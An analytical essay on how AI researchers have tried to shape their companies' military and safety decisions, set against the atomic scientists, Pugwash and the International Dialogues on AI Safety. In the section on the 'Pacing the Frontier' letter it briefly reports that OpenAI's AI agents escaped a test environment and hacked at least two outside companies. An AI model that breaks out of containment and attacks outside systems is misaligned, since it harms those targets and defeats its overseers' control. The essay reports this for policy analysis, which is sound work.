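This analysis treats the managers of all the companies as one player, but a government needs only one capable supplier. After Google gave up Project Maven, Palantir, a company that sells software to armed forces, took over much of the work. If four companies could do a job and each had an independent 80 percent chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). To stop the work, and not just keep their own company out of it, employees have to get several companies to refuse together.

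### The military contracts of 2026

In February 2025, Google's parent company removed Google's promise not to build weapons, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A year later, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept wider military uses. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By 27 February, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter of support, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Fortune (2026) later counted nearly 900. They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together".

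This attempt to get the companies to refuse jointly failed almost at once. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, according to a report in The Atlantic relayed by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that week that OpenAI would also keep its models out of autonomous weapons, but he was already negotiating. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. Employees of rival companies then signed a court filing, in a personal capacity, to support Anthropic's legal fight.

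More than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, wrote to the company's chief executive on Monday 27 April asking him to refuse classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) quotes their reason: "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility". The Franck committee had justified itself similarly in 1945. Google signed the contract at four o'clock that Monday, Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported. Its terms rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight. But IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) quotes a clause that denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", so the managers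 overrode their staff and also gave up their own veto.

Several things had changed since Maven. The letter had a fifth as many signatures, even though the company had roughly doubled in size. Rivals had already accepted similar work, and Anthropic's legal fight showed that refusing the Pentagon could be expensive. The money probably mattered less. Such deals were worth up to $200 million each, while Google's parent took in $109.9 billion in a single quarter, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026).

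Employees at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory in London, have since tried to change how they bargain by forming a union. Middle East Eye reports that 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there were in favour. The employees want Google to restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google said there had been no vote to unionise. In November two unions applied to the government body that can order a ballot.

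A union ballot may not give DeepMind staff a say over which contracts they work on. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports the company's argument that staff may negotiate only over holiday pay and hours. British law does limit compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. The union could still organise people who are willing to stop work, and DeepMind staff have discussed "research strikes".

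### Two disputes at OpenAI

In November 2023, AI researchers made their most effective threat to leave. The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Within five days Altman had returned and most of the directors had left.

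Belfield's account would predict the employees' success. They were hard to replace, almost all of them took part, and another employer would take the whole group. But researchers can have great bargaining power without using it to make AI safer. These employees used theirs to bring back a chief executive, against the wishes of a board whose formal duty was to OpenAI's public mission. They also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

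Shares also gave OpenAI power over its staff. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the story, OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the terms.

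DeepMind faced a similar dispute in 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned over the company's military contracts. She published an employment agreement that bars researchers from ever disparaging the company, and Steinhorn writes that DeepMind is now looking to amend it. Public criticism by people who had left seems to have worked in both cases, but it won them more freedom to speak, which is a much smaller concession for a company than cancelling a contract.

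Kokotajlo left because he feared what future AI might do, while Liguori left because she objected to how armies were using existing AI. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Americans in the field worry more about human extinction than about military contracts. Belfield asked whether AI researchers would stay united, but they may be united on one of these issues and divided on the other.

### Employees and managers on the same side

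In July 2026, fear of future AI led to a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that managers also signed. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts. The letter warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun human control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

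According to the list preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 1,134 employees of AI companies signed the open letter on the first day, 267 of them anonymously. A slightly earlier count, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff. The share among researchers was probably higher, since the staff numbers appear to include employees in other roles, such as lawyers and salespeople.

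The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki went further in September, calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

In 2018 Google's employees pressured their managers. In 2026 employees and managers together asked the government to act, because each company feared falling behind if it slowed down alone. Threatening to resign does not solve that problem, since Anthropic's staff cannot slow OpenAI by leaving Anthropic. The letter therefore depended on expertise, and Belfield's first set of conditions fits it better than his second. The signers had access and technical authority. Their credibility is easier to attack, because the companies that backed the letter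 also stand to gain or lose from any rules. thezvi notes that some opponents dismiss such efforts as a pursuit of profit.

Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the letter played down the danger. It says only that a good future "is not guaranteed", although experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is small or overwhelming. Thezvi answers that vaguer wording let people who disagree about the risk sign the letter. Szilard likewise softened his petition in 1945 to gain support.

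### What automated research does to scarcity

The signers of the July letter feared an event that would also affect their own jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how much of the company's research its agents can do. Without human help, the agents completed 46 percent of the tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

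OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

If that is right, each researcher with agents does the work of about 1.7 without them, so a company loses more when one person leaves. But it can also survive a larger walkout. If four members of a team of ten left, the other six could still do as much as all ten did without agents. The company would fall behind rivals with intact teams but could keep working. These numbers come from a hypothetical question, and the respondents had no reason to think about strikes.

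The effect also depends on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that delivers models to users. Liguori argues that AI companies could not withstand a strike because their systems need continuous maintenance. Given OpenAI's figures, that argument is still plausible for the code behind its products, but less so for supervising training.

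Ideas may keep their scarcity value longer than anything else researchers contribute. The people OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models, came from humans. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

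Belfield's scarcity argument still holds for the best researchers, but probably not for much longer. Scarcity never protected everyone in the industry. In July more than 4,500 Google workers asked for protection against layoffs, while DeepMind has had no layoffs for years. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that AI makes researchers replaceable too.

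### Leaving or staying

AI researchers can move to a rival, and most can say more about why they left than scientists on the Manhattan Project could, who had no competitor to join and whose speech secrecy rules limited even after they left. But when Rotblat resigned, he withdrew his labour from the only serious bomb project in the world, whereas a researcher who moves from one leading AI company to another mostly shifts the work elsewhere. Such moves can reward a more careful employer, but they do little to slow the field.

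AI researchers also have more money to lose. Companies usually hand over shares in stages across several years, so anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. Those who stay have a financial interest in the company's growth, even if they think it is growing too fast.

The case for leaving is strongest when a person is hard to replace and has failed to change anything from inside. Belfield thinks the atomic scientists stayed too readily. He points out that Oppenheimer, Fermi and other leading physicists opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, were overruled, and continued to take part in the programme. Someone who stays after losing the argument shows managers that they can ignore the next objection. Leaving can also free a person to speak, unless a contract forbids it.

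The case for staying is that a resignation may make matters worse if the replacement is just as able and cares less about the danger. Employees also see problems first and can move to work that reduces them. OpenAI estimates that contributions to its safety and alignment research rose 77 percent between January and September 2026, partly because existing staff switched to it. This is a rough measure of effort and does not show that its models became safer, but the staff who switched could not have done that work if they had resigned.

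A threat to leave can combine some of the benefits of both, as OpenAI's staff found in 2023, but only if many people join in and managers believe them. One person's resignation removes an ally from the group that stays, as happened when Liguori, who had been part of the union effort at DeepMind, left before the ballot. But employees who are still there think the bad publicity she caused may have made the company more cautious with them.

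## Scientists talking across rival states: Pugwash and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Petitions and resignations put pressure on a scientist's own employer or government, but not on a foreign rival. Scientists have also tried to reach the other side directly through Track II dialogue, which consists of unofficial talks between experts from rival states, meant to inform official ones. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) explains that participants may have close contacts in government but speak only for themselves. This guide for organisers of such talks on AI, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, draws most of its historical lessons from the Pugwash Conferences.

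### From the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to Pugwash

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, alarmed by the hydrogen bomb, drafted a manifesto for eminent scientists of different political views to sign. Einstein signed it days before his death in April 1955, and Russell released it in London that July, with Rotblat chairing the press conference. The eleven signatories included Joliot-Curie, who had defeated Szilard's secrecy plan by publishing a paper in 1939 and was by then a prominent Communist. The manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and invited scientists to meet and assess the danger.

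Russell and his colleagues planned to hold the meeting in India, but the Suez crisis of 1956 prevented it. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton then offered to pay for holding it in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born. Twenty-two people from ten countries came in July 1957, including seven Americans, three Soviet scientists and one Chinese physicist. Szilard was there, as was Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report.

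Participants came as individuals, met in private and did not reveal afterwards who had said what. According to Guest and colleagues, the organising committee thought the conferences depended on this confidentiality. A busy social programme gave people more chances to talk informally. The organisers also believed that scientists could put national loyalties aside, at least for a while. The historians Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse, whom Guest and colleagues cite, regard this belief as partly a myth, since nobody really gave up their allegiances. But they think it helped to preserve goodwill when relations between the governments were bad.

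The Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. This limited what they could say, but it also meant that arguments they accepted might reach people in power.

### How an argument against missile defence reached Moscow

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a good test of what such meetings can do, because Soviet officials at first rejected the idea behind it. American specialists had concluded that defences against missiles would feed an arms race. Suppose each side keeps 100 missiles for retaliation, and one side builds a defence that might stop half of the other's. The other side now needs 200 missiles to be sure that 100 get through. If the defence turns out to stop only a tenth, 180 get through, and the country that built it is worse off than before.

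Defences could also make a first strike more tempting. A country that destroyed 80 of its rival's 100 missiles on the ground would face retaliation from only 20, and even a modest defence might stop those. A rival that saw the defence being built would therefore have reason to fear an attack.

The argument reached the Soviet leadership slowly:

1. In early 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper against missile defence. The Soviet participants were unconvinced, because protecting one's own people seemed obviously right to them.
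2. A smaller Soviet–American group then went on discussing the subject. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, who had been at the first Pugwash meeting, led the American side, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the other.
3. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it angrily.
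4. A month later the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the Soviet leadership in favour of an American proposal that both countries hold off building missile defences. The leadership refused to let him publish an article on the subject.
5. In June 1968 the Soviet government agreed to discuss limits on defences as well as on offensive missiles. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each.

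The political scientist Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), traces the treaty to an epistemic community of American arms control experts. He argues that they developed the theory at home and persuaded their own government, and that scientists and diplomats then spread the idea to the Soviet Union. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), pays more attention to the Soviet side. He argues that the centralised Soviet system gave outsiders few ways to influence policy, but that an idea could change policy quickly once it reached the top. Soviet scientists with access to the leadership therefore mattered a great deal, and they got arguments from their meetings with Americans.

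The Soviet change of mind has other possible explanations. The defences around Moscow were expensive and worked poorly. The United States had announced its own system in September 1967, and the Soviet offer to talk came three days after the Senate voted to fund it, so Soviet leaders may have feared losing a race in defences. McNamara's meeting with Kosygin also shows that they would have heard the argument without Pugwash. The scientists probably made it more familiar and credible in Moscow, but the order of events cannot show that the treaty depended on them.

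It is also hard to separate Pugwash's influence from that of the people who attended it. Doty's group grew out of the conferences but met separately, and several of the Americans had advised presidents. The conferences themselves had a poor reputation in Washington, partly because Eaton, who paid for many of the early ones, seemed too friendly to communism. Guest and colleagues report that the Johnson administration avoided Pugwash for fear of political attacks, although Johnson's own defence secretary argued against missile defence at Glassboro.

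### Five meetings on AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023. The conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The organisers' announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, says they wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks and inform talks between governments. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, now runs the series.

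| Meeting | Some of those who took part | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | The four conveners; Max Tegmark of MIT; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Coordinated global action on safety research and regulation |
| Beijing, March 2024 | The conveners; Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner; the former diplomat Fu Ying; the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI | Red lines: no AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
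| Venice, September 2024 | The conveners; Hinton; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Sam Bowman of Anthropic | An international body, safety cases and funds for verification research |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton, Yao and Russell; Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mandatory safety testing and monitoring, red lines that others can verify, and AI that is safe by design |
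| London, April 2026 | The four conveners | Joint work by states to prevent cyber and biological attacks that use AI |

Participants at the Venice meeting worked out how governments might enforce the Beijing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes an international body that would bring together national safety authorities. The body would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, such as registering advanced models and agreeing on warning signs that trigger a response. States could eventually enforce the rules by closing their markets to developers who broke them.

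Under the same proposal, a developer whose model passed a set level of ability would have to present a safety case before releasing it. A safety case is a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe, so the burden of proof would fall on the developer rather than the regulator. The verification funds would pay for methods of checking developers' and other states' claims about their systems. The archived statement sets the Funds' size at "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, while the version printed in the magazine Noema sets an eventual target of a third.

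The London meeting's statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), describes a much closer danger. It predicts that within a year people with minimal resources will gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and judges some damage likely. It asks governments and developers to make a binding legal agreement on the levels of ability that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. It also asks developers to give trusted defenders early access to models so that they can repair weaknesses first, and to check the identity of anyone who uses the most dangerous ones.

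In Beijing two years earlier, the scientists had wanted to ban AI that could conduct cyberattacks. Companies built such AI anyway, and in London the scientists asked who should be allowed to use it. They also said the United States and China had a special responsibility.

### Who compares IDAIS with Pugwash

Noema's editor, Gardels, makes the comparison most explicitly. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, he calls IDAIS "a similarly urgent exchange across divides" and says Pugwash was influential in achieving the ABM Treaty, the partial ban on nuclear tests, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He gives no evidence for any of these claims. He is also connected to IDAIS through the Berggruen Institute, which he co-founded and which publishes Noema and co-hosted the Venice meeting.

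The organisers have been more careful. The Beijing statement said in general terms that scientists and governments had worked together in the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe. Fynn Heide, who co-founded the Safe AI Forum, wrote the IAPS guide with two others, so at least one organiser had studied Pugwash closely. The guide uses Pugwash mainly for practical lessons about confidentiality, funding and trust, and warns that a case from decades ago may no longer apply. It also notes that Chinese scientists had relatively little to do with Pugwash during the Cold War.

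### Access to governments and independence from companies

IDAIS has had good access to the Chinese government. Participants presented their statements to senior officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and several Chinese signatories work closely with the state. Signatories of the Beijing statement included the heads of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Guest and colleagues describe as a state-funded, quasi-government organisation. Like the Soviet scientists at Pugwash, these signatories may be less free to speak but better placed to pass on what they hear.

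The comparison is weaker on the American side. In Adler's account of the ABM Treaty, the American government adopted the experts' theory before pressing it on the Soviet Union. The organisers' accounts of the IDAIS meetings describe no similar briefings for senior American officials. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

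Gardels puts his hope in "disinterested scientists" with inside knowledge of the technology. The Safe AI Forum takes no money from companies that develop AI, so it has avoided the trouble that Eaton's money caused Pugwash. But some signatories of the statements have an obvious stake in the industry. ByteDance's head of research and Zhipu's chief executive signed in Beijing. Zhipu's chief scientist and Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice. Their presence makes the group less independent, but it also means that some of the people who would have to follow the rules have helped to write them.

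### Talking about safety without giving away secrets

The case against missile defence depended on simple reasoning about costs and numbers, so scientists could explain it without describing their own country's missiles. AI safety is harder to discuss this way, because research that makes a system safer often also makes it more capable. Guest and colleagues worry that talks could spread such knowledge, speed up progress and make companies unwilling to send their staff. But they think the added risk is small, since researchers who want to share a result can already publish it, and those who want to keep it secret will be careful in front of rivals.

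The guide describes two other ways talks could do harm. Participants who hear how powerful AI may become might go home wanting to build it faster, and the writers say they have seen people react this way. Participants might also lose influence at home if others accuse them of helping an adversary. That danger has grown since 2023. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on 8 September 2026 three American government agencies accused six Chinese companies of stealing the output of American models, and that China denied the accusation.

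A later IAPS brief distinguishes between teaching a rival to build something dangerous and revealing how advanced one's own country's work is. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* lists subjects that experts should be able to discuss without doing either. They can compare regulations, discuss where to draw red lines and explain how a company assesses risk before a release. They can also share some technical methods, such as ways to detect when a system behaves abnormally or test whether it could evade human oversight. Most of what IDAIS has asked for falls within this list.

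### Checking that the other side complies

Compliance with the ABM Treaty was relatively easy to check. Missile defences need large radars that take years to build, and satellites can photograph them. The treaty also forbade each country to interfere with the other's satellites. Nobody can photograph an AI model's capabilities, and a developer can copy or change the model without building anything visible.

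The Venice participants knew this, so they wanted to fund verification research. They suggested independent audits, tamper-resistant records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The ABM negotiators could rely on existing satellites, but AI negotiators would need methods that are still being developed. The lack of these methods is a bigger obstacle than any lack of trust between scientists, and more meetings will not remove it unless they lead to verification research.

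Pugwash has reached a similar view. On 13 July 2026 it brought together 20 specialists in computing, physics, law, politics and industry. *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, its report on the meeting, says that arms control offers useful lessons but is not a model to copy, because AI has many uses and private companies develop much of it. It says that rules will come in several layers, from binding prohibitions to industry codes, and that there is no reason to wait for perfect verification before agreeing that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

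The Pugwash workshop recommended that future rules cover the military use of AI and leave most AI development alone. IDAIS wants to restrict the development of the most dangerous systems, whoever builds them. The Pugwash approach would require less of governments and fits the organisation's experience, but it would do little about an AI system that escaped its developer's control.

Pugwash then helped organise a three-day assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts near Rome. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* reports that the organisation's secretary general, Karen Hallberg, compared the present to the start of the nuclear age. The assembly ended with a declaration of six principles on AI, nuclear weapons and the military.

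### Have the dialogues influenced governments?

Zhang, one of the four conveners, makes the most direct claim of influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' announcement of the Venice results, he says that many governments, including China's, have used the IDAIS statements as "a critical and credible source of references" in making policy. He is well placed to know, but he names no law or official, and as a convener he has an interest in showing that the dialogues had influence.

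The official talks of 2026 look more impressive. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing in May. In September they agreed to set one up, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. These differ mainly in what they call the technology, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two countries also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

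These plans resemble what the scientists had asked for. The Venice statement called for incident reporting, and the London statement, published weeks after the April meeting, called for testing before release and for leading AI countries to share information about threats. But many other people had proposed such measures, and governments had their own reasons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The hacking by OpenAI's agents in July also made it easier to imagine an incident that one government might need to explain to the other.

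The agreement on military AI is even harder to credit to IDAIS. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of the five IDAIS meetings had focused on military command, and the IAPS guide had advised organisers to say little about military uses. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A separate Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution and a Tsinghua centre, in which Fu Ying took part, had been discussing military AI since 2019.

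To show that IDAIS caused any of this, a historian would need evidence that officials changed their position after hearing the scientists, or internal documents that use the scientists' arguments. Evangelista gathered this kind of evidence for the ABM Treaty. Similar evidence about IDAIS may exist in Beijing, where the scientists met officials, but it could take decades to become public.

The agreements may also achieve little. Bessent first said the military agreement covered "any military decisions", then said it covered major operations. The Pugwash workshop had warned in July that a person who approves an AI system's recommendation may have only nominal control if the system chooses what they see and leaves them no time to question the recommendation. On the incident channel, Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes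 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told them the channel could still work without much trust, because each country only has to accept that both are vulnerable.

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that the talks would reduce competition, since companies on both sides will keep looking for an advantage. Lim and Kok add that the official plans give companies no role. IDAIS does include people from leading developers in both countries, and they could tell officials what a useful incident report needs to contain.
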